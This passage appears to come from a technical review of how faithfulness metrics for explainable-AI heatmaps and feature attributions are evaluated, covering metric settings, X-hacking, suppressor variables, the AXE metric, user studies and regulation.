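Averaging over settings removes the choice of one setting, but someone still has to decide which settings to include. Suppose a researcher starts with uniform noise and one blur on MNIST, then adds blurs of slightly different widths that rank the methods in the same order as the first. The Mean Resilience Ranks would change as follows:

| Feasible set | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
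|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise and one blur | 0.33 | **0.17** | 0.50 |
| Uniform noise and two blurs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Uniform noise and three blurs | **0.17** | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Two extra blurs are enough to make LRP the winner, although they add almost no information. Each would be easy to defend by itself. The set that Wickstrøm and colleagues used gives two-thirds of the weight to noise and one-third to blur, only because it contains two kinds of noise. They warn that a badly chosen feasible set could make manipulation worse and say that choosing one well requires expertise in the subject.

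The result can also depend on which explanation methods are included. In a comparison of only LRP and saliency under uniform noise and one blur, saliency wins under noise and LRP wins under blur, so their average ranks tie. Adding KernelSHAP puts saliency ahead, because KernelSHAP falls between the two under noise but below both under blur. Averaging ranks is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which adding a losing candidate can change who wins. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the ranks depend on the set of methods and can't be meaningfully compared across tasks.

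Some settings may be exact duplicates. The deletion curve depends only on the order of the features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses this property to train an explanation method directly on the area under such curves. If normalisation in the experiments means subtracting the mean of the attributions and dividing by their standard deviation, it keeps the order, so the 18 settings contain only nine different tests, apart from new random noise in the replaced pixels.

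On MNIST, group size also seems to have little effect once the areas are averaged. If so, most of the difference comes from the three replacements. Each replacement appears equally often, so the duplicates don't bias the average, but they make the evidence look broader than it is.

Reporting many settings also takes a lot of computation. Scoring one MNIST heatmap under all 18 settings takes 588 runs of the network, compared with 28 for the base setting. Testing only the three replacements, with groups of 28 pixels and no normalisation, takes 84. Wickstrøm and colleagues name the added computation as a main drawback of their proposal, but a researcher could avoid much of it by first checking on a few images which hyperparameters change the ranking.

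### What an average over settings leaves out

Ranking first under every setting is a stronger result than having the best average rank, because it holds however the settings are weighted or duplicated. Adding a different setting could still overturn it. When no method ranks first everywhere, readers learn more from the ranking under each replacement than from the average. In the MNIST example, a researcher could report that saliency did best with uniform noise and LRP did best with blur.

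Averaging also treats every included setting as valid. Wickstrøm and colleagues say it is desirable for an explanation method to do well across all hyperparameter settings. This is reasonable if the settings are different ways to measure the same quality, but less so if one of them is faulty, such as replacing pixels with black on a black background. The researcher should leave such a setting out, but this requires a judgement about validity that averaging was supposed to avoid.

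The settings may also measure different qualities. In the two-feature model, the gradient scores better with one pair of replacement values and input times gradient scores better with the other, so averaging the two settings produces a tie. Each result is correct for its own reference point, so a user who cares about one of them gets a worse answer from the average. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank two explanations in opposite orders in at least one case. They argue that the context in which people will use an explanation can support some evaluation choices over others. If it does, giving the rejected options equal weight ignores that information.

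Researchers also need to check which settings a reported average covers. Saifullah and colleagues publish mean ranks for each quality and each kind of document task. The patterns for individual tasks broadly match the overall ranking, which supports their results across tasks. But the metrics share the same replacement values, so these averages provide no evidence about results with other values.

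Møller and colleagues follow a common practice of filling removed pixels with zeros for the deletion curve and with a blurred copy of the image for the insertion curve, which adds features back. If both curves used the same replacement, the two areas as they define them would always add up to 1, so the second curve would provide no new information. Using two replacements is better than using one, but because the curve and the replacement change together, it is hard to tell which of them caused a disagreement.

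### Scoring an explanation against its inverse

Eiras-Franco and colleagues instead keep a single setting but change what the score is compared with. A user can't tell from a deletion score alone whether a better explanation was available. The same score may be better than the scores of nearly all possible feature orderings on one image and ordinary on another.

They set three requirements for a more informative score:

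1. It should show whether an explanation is better or worse than the average of all possible explanations.
2. It should preserve the original metric's ranking of explanations.
3. It should be cheap to compute.

Their answer is the Quality Gap Estimate, introduced earlier with MetaQuantus. It subtracts the score of the reversed heatmap instead of the score of one random heatmap or the average score of several.

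Eiras-Franco and colleagues used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, to measure how well each approach preserved the original ranking. The Quality Gap Estimate had a tau of 0.70 on the ten-feature dataset described earlier, where it kept about 85% of pairs in order, and 0.74 on a second dataset with nine features. The random comparison matched these results only with more than six random heatmaps.

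The random comparison probably changes the ranking because each explanation is compared with its own random heatmap. A researcher comparing several methods on one image could draw a single random heatmap and subtract its score from all of them. This would preserve the ranking and require only one extra run of the metric per image, while reversing each heatmap requires one per explanation. Eiras-Franco and colleagues therefore measured the advantage of reversal over fresh random heatmaps, not over a shared one.

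On larger datasets, they sampled 10,000 random orderings for each of 25 inputs. The table shows how much higher tau was with the reversed heatmap than with one random heatmap.

| Test with Pixel-Flipping | Gain in tau |
|---|---|
| News articles | 0.09 |
| MNIST | 0.21 |
| CIFAR, blocks of 4 by 4 pixels | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, blocks of 32 by 32 pixels | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| ImageNet, single pixels | 0.02 to 0.04 |

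The benefit is small for single pixels in large photographs, and it also depends on the metric. On ImageNet, reversing the heatmap raised tau by 0.37 to 0.40 for Faithfulness Estimate, but by less than 0.01 for Faithfulness Correlation. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to that metric's instability between runs.

They also repeated the test on networks trained with masked inputs, to reduce the effect of out-of-distribution images. The reversed heatmap still preserved the ranking better than a random heatmap did, even on an untrained network where all the explanations had nearly the same score. Good order preservation therefore does not show that the differences between explanations are large enough to matter.

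#### What a gap of zero means

Reversing a heatmap's ordering changes only the sign of its gap, so the gaps over all possible orderings are always centred on zero. A gap near zero does not necessarily indicate an average explanation, although Eiras-Franco and colleagues interpret it that way.

Suppose a network can recognise a bird from its beak alone or its wings alone, and the tail has no effect. The metric adds parts in order of importance and gives a higher score the earlier the network recognises the bird. The order beak, tail, wings gets the best possible score because the beak is enough. The reversed order (wings, tail, beak) gets the same score because the wings are also enough. The gap between the two scores is zero, even though no order would score higher.

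The order beak, wings, tail also gets the best possible score, but its reverse starts with the useless tail and scores lower, so the gap is positive. The Quality Gap Estimate therefore ranks the order with the tail last higher, while the original metric gives both orders the same score. This change in ranking is an improvement, but it also raises a doubt about the second requirement, because a transformation that perfectly preserved the original ranking would preserve its mistakes too.

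#### The replacement value still matters

The reversed heatmap uses the same replacement value as the original, so any problem with that value remains. The two-feature model shows this clearly. Smaller areas are better here, so a negative gap is good.

| Replacement values (a, b) | Explanation method | Area | Area when reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient | 2.75 | 2.25 | +0.5 |
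| (0, 0) | Input times gradient | 2.25 | 2.75 | −0.5 |
| (0, 2) | Gradient | 3.25 | 3.75 | −0.5 |
| (0, 2) | Input times gradient | 3.75 | 3.25 | +0.5 |

The gap makes the scores easier to interpret. When the replacement values change, the gradient goes from the worse of the two possible orders to the better one, even though its area rises from 2.75 to 3.25, which looks like a worse result. The gap reflects the improvement by changing from +0.5 to −0.5. However, the winner still changes with the replacement value.

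For Pixel-Flipping, reversing the heatmap is the same as reversing the order of removal, so the gap equals the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues, which Eiras-Franco and colleagues cite as the work most similar to theirs. Both the stability that Blücher and colleagues found across 40 settings and the remaining disagreement therefore apply to this gap. Researchers who use it still need to try more than one replacement.

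### X-hacking

Manipulating a metric's settings changes an explanation's score. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of manipulation, in which an analyst tries many models until one yields the desired explanation. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying many statistical analyses and reporting only those with a significant result.

For example, a company might want to claim that its model makes little use of a protected characteristic. Many models can predict the same data about equally well, and they may rely on different features. The analyst could keep the models that are at least as accurate as some baseline, which makes them defensible, and report one whose SHAP values support the claim.

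Sharma and colleagues first tried this with ordinary software. On each of 23 tabular datasets, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and noted its most important feature. They then ran an automated model-building tool for an hour and looked for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer among the top three. For about a third of the datasets, they found none. For roughly another third, the feature was outside the top three in almost every more accurate model.

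They also built a search that improved accuracy while reducing the chosen feature's SHAP values. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of those.

In a longer test, they allowed 12 hours of search for each of 92 features. The search found no defensible model for 20 features, which they describe as robust to X-hacking. However, a model counted as defensible if it was accurate enough, whatever its explanation, so the search may have failed because the random forest's accuracy was hard to beat. An analyst who could justify a slightly less accurate model might still succeed.

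Simulations suggest that X-hacking is easiest when features share information. If two columns of a table measure nearly the same thing, a model can rely on either one without losing accuracy. Sharma and colleagues say that a model has no such choice when all the features are independent.

X-hacking differs from manipulating settings in that an X-hacked explanation may be faithful. Two equally accurate models can use different features, and the SHAP values may describe each model correctly. A researcher misleads readers by presenting one model's explanation as a fact about the data and leaving out the models with different explanations. A perfect faithfulness metric wouldn't detect this. When someone manipulates settings instead, the model and its explanations stay the same, and a better metric could expose the problem.

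Checking for manipulated metric settings should also take less work than checking for X-hacking, because the auditor doesn't have to build many alternative models from the raw data. The auditor needs only the existing network, inputs and heatmaps to compute the scores again under other settings.

Sharma and colleagues suggest plotting the explanation values from many plausible models and marking where the reported value falls. The same plot would work for metric settings if the horizontal axis showed the difference between two explanation methods' scores. In the MNIST example, saliency beats LRP by 4.96 with uniform noise and loses by 3.65 with blur, so the plot would make it easy to notice if a paper reported only the blur result.

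A value at the edge of the plot doesn't prove manipulation, because a researcher may have had a good reason for an unusual setting. The plot also depends on which alternatives the auditor includes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the models an auditor tries may not be representative, and a feasible set may not be either.

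## The objection that correctness must be defined first

Averaging over settings assumes that they all measure the same quality. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that the field has rarely defined that quality. Researchers usually design an explanation method first and look for uses afterwards, so importance ends up defined as whatever the algorithm computes. Until someone states what a correct explanation contains, a metric has nothing definite to measure, and tuning it can't help.

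Those who raise this objection propose that researchers first find out what a particular group of users needs to know, write it down as a formal problem, and design a method to solve it. Researchers would then check the method by mathematical analysis and on data with known answers. They would leave secondary qualities such as robustness, which many current evaluations start with, until last.

Other researchers agree that the purpose comes first but define it by results. They consider an explanation good if it helps someone make a better decision or predict what the model will do.

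### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure also rises with age. A model can predict the disease better if it adjusts blood pressure for age, even though age alone does not predict who is ill. Haufe and colleagues call a feature like age a suppressor variable.

Their simplest example has a target $y$, a feature $x_2$ that is unrelated to it, and a feature $x_1$ that mixes the two:

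$$x_1 = y - x_2$$

Let $y$ and $x_2$ each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let $x_1 = y - x_2$. The best linear model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, which cancels $x_2$ and returns $y$ exactly. Both features have a mean of 0, which can serve as the replacement value.

| $y$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | Output | Output with $x_2$ replaced | Output with $x_1$ replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
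| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, removing $x_2$ first gives outputs of 1, 0, 0 and an area under the deletion curve of 0.25. Removing $x_1$ first gives 1, 1, 0 and an area of 0.75. Lower is better, so the explanation that ranks the suppressor, $x_2$, first scores better. In the second row, the explanation that ranks $x_1$ first scores better. Over all four rows, replacing either feature changes the output by 1 on average, so the two features are equally important under a faithfulness metric.

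The result is different if the metric measures association with the target. The correlation with $y$ is 0.71 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so under this metric an explanation that marks $x_2$ includes an irrelevant feature.

A more realistic replacement doesn't remove the conflict. When $x_1$ is 0, the data contain $x_2$ = +1 and $x_2$ = −1 equally often. Filling in $x_2$ from those cases gives an average output of 0, so the output drops by the same amount as before.

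Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for popular explanation methods on a two-feature problem with correlated noise. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one case) and Shapley values among the methods that do this, along with pixel-flipping. The 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data were probably suppressors too.

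Haufe and colleagues stress that a suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large. In a noisier version of the example, $x_1$ is the target plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and $x_2$ is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$. If the two noises have correlation $c$, the best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the informative feature. Part of that weight depends on the units, because measuring $x_2$ on a scale with smaller numbers increases its weight. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation removes the effect of units. The suppressor's typical contribution is then never larger than the informative feature's, and in this example it is about half as large. Explanation methods that multiply by the feature's value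 therefore limit the problem but don't remove it.

### Whether an explanation should mark the suppressor

Whether $x_2$ should be highlighted depends on who will use the explanation. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know about $x_2$, because the model fails without it. A scientist looking for risk factors would be misled by an explanation that highlights it. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to age also has to find out whether the model uses age to predict job performance or to correct a test on which older applicants score lower for reasons unrelated to the job.

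Even the question of whether the output depends on $x_2$ has two correct answers. Overwriting $x_2$ in the model's input changes the output, but if $x_2$ changes in the world, $x_1$ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the output stays the same.

Consistency tests can't determine which metric to use here, because the deletion score and the correlation could both be perfectly stable. Knowing the model isn't enough either, because the function $x_1 + x_2$ would mean something else if the two features were independent pieces of evidence about the target. A metric that takes only the model, one input and an explanation would give the same score in both cases, because the difference is in the training data.

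Haufe and colleagues offer one formal criterion, the Statistical Association Property. An explanation method has this property if it gives non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Pattern, which relates the model's output to each feature separately, is one method that meets the criterion in their examples. Here the output is uncorrelated with $x_2$, so Pattern gives $x_2$ zero importance.

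Haufe and colleagues describe the property as necessary, though not sufficient, for several common purposes of explanations, including scientific discovery. That seems too strict. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is present, and each gene is present in half the population, independently of the other. People with the first gene are then no more likely to be ill than people without it, and the same is true of the second gene. Marking either gene violates the property, although together they determine who is ill. Haufe and colleagues include interactions between genes among the discoveries people hope to make with explainable AI.

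*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that a suppressor is unrelated to the target by itself but becomes related to it once the other feature is known. The same is true of each gene, so loosening the definition to count this kind of association would accept both the genes and the suppressor. Telling them apart requires knowing what causes what.

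A formal definition covers only the problem it was written for. Haufe and colleagues accept this and expect several definitions of correctness, one for each kind of use. They also acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users wanted, so they recommend agreeing on it with people from different professions. This still requires judgement, but people make those judgements earlier and write them down, so others can dispute them.

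It is uncertain how often the problem affects real explanations. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors occur widely in real datasets, but *Scrutinizing XAI* says that their effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends simulations that resemble the data in question.

### AXE

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, begin with what people use explanations for. They cite user studies suggesting that useful explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Based on this, they propose a test without human participants, which checks whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to recover the model's output.

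They set out three principles for a metric.

- Local contextualisation: the metric should not always favour the same explanation for every input.
- Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation for every model.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

Some benchmarks compare explanations of a linear model with the model's weights, which breaks the first two principles. A test that checks only the order and signs of the attributions gives an explanation the same score whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. The third principle rules out deletion tests that use unrealistic replacement values.

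Their metric, AXE, works on tables of data as follows.

1. For one case, take the $n$ features with the largest attributions.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ most similar cases in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the original case from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case and report how often the prediction is right.

The search should exclude the case itself, since it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour when $k$ = 1. Users can also compute the score for every $n$ and take the area under the resulting curve.

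In one example, the data form four clusters centred on (±2, ±2), and the model returns 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive. An explanation that names $x_1$ gets an AXE score near 1, and one that names $x_2$ gets about 0.5, for a very wide range of $k$. Rawal and colleagues compare this with PGI, which adds noise to the top-ranked features and averages the change in output. PGI is 0 for both explanations until the noise is wide enough to push $x_1$ below zero, and noise that wide often produces unrealistic cases.

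The main experiment on AXE concerns fairwashing, which means making a discriminatory model look fair. It used an existing attack to build models whose decisions depend only on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but which lead LIME or SHAP to highlight an innocent "foil" feature. Each metric then scored handwritten explanations that named either the protected feature or a foil. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten combinations of dataset and attack, PGI in seven, and PGU, which adds noise to the least important features, in three.

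This is good evidence that AXE resists attacks that rely on unrealistic inputs. But the foils were easy to reject because none came close to predicting the model's decisions. Explanations that named the protected feature scored at least 0.955, while those that named a foil scored between 0.68 and 0.77. If postcode matched race perfectly in the data, an explanation naming postcode would score as high as one naming race, whichever feature the model used.

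*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney et al., 2026) extends the argument to sets of models that perform about equally well, and again reports that AXE detects every case of fairwashing. AXE resists the attack because it uses only the dataset, the model's predictions and the explanations. For the same reason, if two models make identical predictions on the dataset, AXE gives the same explanation the same score for both, even if one model uses race and the other a perfect substitute.

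AXE also has settings to choose. Rawal and colleagues found broadly similar results for $k$ = 1, 3, 5 and 9, but $n$ can change whether the metric rewards naming a suppressor. In the suppressor example with $n$ = 1, naming the suppressor $x_2$ scores 0.5 and naming $x_1$ scores 0.75. If we add a third feature of pure noise and set $n$ to 2, naming $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores 1, while naming $x_1$ and the noise scores 0.75.

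Scores for a single case are also coarse. For one diabetes prediction with $k$ = 5, Rawal and colleagues report scores of 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. They conclude that SHAP is the most useful, but its score differs from that of Integrated Gradients by only one neighbour out of five.

### Asking people to predict the model

AXE replaces the human user with a search for similar cases. Other researchers have tested people directly, with discouraging early results. In a 50-person experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), people using heatmaps correctly judged which of two concepts mattered more to the network 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that heatmaps helped people learn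 which image features a network responds to, but were of very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether faithfulness scores predict this kind of help. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from the 723 who passed screening. Each participant saw five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. Participants then predicted the network's output for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the cycle twice more. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because a heatmap that simply encoded the prediction would otherwise let participants answer perfectly.

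The Utility score divides the accuracy of participants who trained with heatmaps by the accuracy of those who trained without them, then combines the results from the three sessions. A score of 1 means the heatmaps gave no benefit.

| Explanation method | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
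| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky network relied on background such as snow, which a heatmap can reveal. After three sessions, people trained with GradCAM predicted the network's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% without heatmaps. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of the image the network uses but not what it detects there, so highlighting a fox's ears helps little if the two species have similar ears.

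The deletion score had a weak and possibly negative relation to Utility. Some of the least useful methods in the first two tasks had some of the best faithfulness scores. These results don't support using the deletion score to predict usefulness, but they can't show that the two are unrelated, because each task compared only six methods. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

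The methods also differ in ways other than faithfulness, since some produce smooth heatmaps and others speckled ones. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by varying only correctness. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would assign each line to class A or class B. The class depended on a peak or a valley hidden among similar-looking ones, and a heatmap marked its location. For three of the four groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap sideways so that only part of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more without feedback.

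| Overlap with the correct region | Mean prediction accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and lowering the overlap to 55% made little further difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

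So correctness affects what people can learn from a heatmap, at least in this artificial task. If correctness helps people but the deletion score doesn't predict help, as Colin and colleagues found, then either the score is a poor measure of correctness, or the differences between current methods are too small to matter beside other features of the heatmaps. The two studies can't show which explanation is right, because Baer and colleagues defined correctness as overlap with a known region, and nobody has shown how to convert a deletion score to that scale.

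### Eight replacement values and 37 analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied a task closer to ordinary work. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as credit applications and financial transactions, drawn from five datasets. The explanations were Shapley values in eight versions, which differed in how they filled in absent features. The rest of the screen was identical, so the experiment compared these ways of filling in absent features by their effect on people.

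The table shows four of the versions. An odds ratio above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation, except for clarity, where the comparison is with an average explanation.

| Replacement for absent features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Correct decision | Rated clear | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Each feature sampled separately | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
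| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Zero had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. Across individual cases, no standard metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such metrics are useful for debugging but cannot replace tests with users.

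None of the eight versions reliably improved decisions. A moderate benefit is still possible, because the 95% interval for the best version runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. The deletion scores are also imprecise, with standard deviations of around 0.1, so zero's lead on that metric is very uncertain.

Results are similar for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a higher salary on a loan application. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak correlations between automatic metrics and people's ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. Combining several metrics did not reliably improve the prediction of ratings.

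### Skill, presentation and persuasion

People's success doesn't depend on the explanation alone. Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants in Baer and colleagues' study reached 80% accuracy. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the line underneath. They may have needed clearer instructions more than a better explanation method. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) describes a case in which heatmaps improved diagnoses only when shown with the AI's predictions and scores.

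A metric tuned to match human success would also reflect these effects. It might favour smooth heatmaps because novices read them more easily, and then rank methods wrongly for experts. Testing all the explanations on the same screen with the same kind of user, and including a control group that sees no explanation, reduces this risk, but the results may not hold for other users or screens.

Explanations can also convince people without informing them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that, with an assistant that teaches chess concepts, most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. In Baer and colleagues' study, 37% of participants in the group with 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI works, although the group's predictions were close to guesses. Several of the Shapley versions raised analysts'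 confidence without making them more accurate. Ratings of satisfaction, clarity or confidence are therefore a poor basis for choosing a metric.

Asking people to predict the model's output is a better test, because a persuasive but wrong explanation should lead to wrong predictions. Measuring the quality of people's own decisions is less reliable because, as with human-drawn masks, an unfaithful heatmap can outscore a faithful one. A heatmap that highlighted a tumour would help a doctor even if the network had relied on a mark that one hospital prints on its scans.

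*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) responds to this with a definition that requires an explanation both to be provably correct and to measurably help a member of a specified group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. This definition excludes the misleading tumour heatmap, but it leaves "provably correct" undefined, so the problem that Haufe and colleagues raise remains.

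### The argument from regulation

Law might supply the missing purpose. *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, a 2025 position paper, argues that companies can't show that they comply with transparency rules while metrics remain inconsistent and easy to manipulate. It cites Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable. The paper asks researchers, companies and regulators to develop benchmarks for particular fields, such as healthcare and finance, based on human judgement and the needs of users and regulators.

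Naming a field does narrow the choice. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, argues that only studies with medical professionals can show whether an explanation is useful. It suggests comparing their speed or accuracy on the same task with and without the explanation.

The position paper also calls for metrics that are both adaptable and resistant to tampering, but these aims conflict. If each field can adapt a metric's settings, developers regain much of the freedom that a standard was meant to remove, unless someone else fixes the settings before the results are known.

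The wording of the law does not settle what a metric should measure either. Under the Act, deployers should be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. For a bank's lending model, that could mean knowing whether a different recorded age would change the decision, which a deletion test can address. It could also mean knowing whether the model treats age as evidence of default, which requires data on how age and default are related. If age is a suppressor, a different recorded age would change the decision, but the model does not treat age as evidence of default.

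## What can justify one setting over another

A stated purpose rules out some settings of a metric, but several usually remain. Two results covered earlier seem to conflict on how much the choice among them matters. Hedström and colleagues found that twelve settings of Faithfulness Correlation were about equally reliable, while Wickstrøm and colleagues found that changing a setting can move an explanation method from last place to first.

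### Equal reliability and opposite rankings

Both results can be true because MetaQuantus compares each setting only with itself. Suppose two settings, A and B, give three explanation methods the invented scores below. Higher scores are better, and the pattern of scores is the same for every image.

| Explanation method | A, original | A, minor change | A, disruptive change | B, original | B, minor change | B, disruptive change |
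|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Occlusion | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Every method keeps its rank after the minor change, and every score falls after the disruptive one. Setting B swaps the scores that setting A gives the gradient and occlusion, so all four MetaQuantus measurements and MC are the same under both settings, even though the gradient ranks first under A and last under B.

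The same would happen with any other scores. MC averages over the explanation methods without regard to which is which, so swapping two methods' scores can't change it. Testing more images would make MC more precise but wouldn't help in choosing between A and B.

The two studies also tested different metrics, and uniform noise is the only replacement value used in both. Hedström and colleagues ran their search only on ImageNet, where Wickstrøm and colleagues had the least success in reversing rankings. The published results therefore don't show whether the twelve settings rank explanation methods differently. Anyone who repeats the search could find out by saving the rankings along with MC.

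Wickstrøm and colleagues also point out that a large spread in scores between settings isn't enough to make manipulation possible, because all the methods' scores could rise and fall together. Rankings change only when the methods respond differently to a change of setting. A researcher can measure this by ranking the methods under each setting and correlating the rankings.

### What consistency is evidence of

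Consistency does limit how good a metric can be. Suppose each run of a metric adds independent random error to a fixed underlying score, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two runs on the same explanations. A standard result in measurement theory is that

$$|\operatorname{corr}(\text{score}, \text{quality})| \le \sqrt{\rho}$$

If a metric's scores from two runs correlate at 0.25, they can't correlate with true quality at more than 0.5. A perfect correlation between runs raises that limit to 1, but the scores' correlation with quality could still be 0 or negative.

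Agreement between different settings can be stronger evidence, depending on how often each setting is right. Suppose two settings each favour the better of two explanations 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and either explanation is equally likely to be the better one. Both settings are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time (0.49/0.58).

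If the two settings always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. If their mistakes are independent but each setting is right only 40% of the time, the explanation they agree on is the better one only 31% of the time. A researcher therefore needs other evidence that each setting does better than chance before counting their agreement as support, and a known-answer test can provide it.

### A high score from random masks

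Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* that high scores don't show quality. If they're right, it makes no sense to choose a setting because it gives a respected explanation method the best score. They built SHAPE, an explanation method that uses random masks to hide parts of a photograph and records how far the network's output drops. A pixel's importance is the average drop over all the masks that hide it. They used 6,000 masks per photograph, each made from a 7-by-7 grid in which every cell had a 10% chance of staying visible.

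SHAPE was compared with GradCAM, its refinement GradCAM++, and RISE, which scores each pixel by the network's average output over random masks that leave that pixel visible. A larger area under the curve is better for insertion, and a smaller one is better for deletion.

| Network and curve | SHAPE | RISE | GradCAM++ | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.684 |
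| ResNet-101, insertion | 0.844 | 0.788 | 0.701 | 0.687 |
| VGG16, insertion | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.642 | 0.614 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.209 | 0.223 |
| ResNet-101, deletion | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.134 | 0.118 |

SHAPE beats both versions of GradCAM in every row and beats RISE in three of the six. But most of its heatmaps are scattered blotches that people can't interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that SHAPE's high scores are misleading and that people need to inspect explanations as well.

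This conclusion relies on human judgement of what a good heatmap looks like. The paper describes SHAPE as faithful to the model, and if a network uses scattered evidence, a faithful heatmap would also look scattered. A better reason for doubt is that SHAPE gave almost the same heatmap for two different classes in one photograph, although that is a single example.

The formulas suggest another problem with calling SHAPE adversarial, which the paper does not discuss. Let $p$ be the probability that a mask leaves a pixel visible, $A$ the average output over all masks, and $R_i$ the RISE value of pixel $i$. The average output over the masks that hide the pixel is then $(A - pR_i)/(1-p)$, so its SHAPE value is

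$$N_i = f(x) - \frac{A - pR_i}{1-p} = \left[f(x) - \frac{A}{1-p}\right] + \frac{p}{1-p}\,R_i$$

The part in brackets is the same for every pixel. So if SHAPE and RISE use the same kind of masks, and enough of them, they rank the pixels identically and get the same insertion and deletion scores. This assumes that each mask either shows or hides a pixel completely and that SHAPE counts a rise in output as a negative drop.

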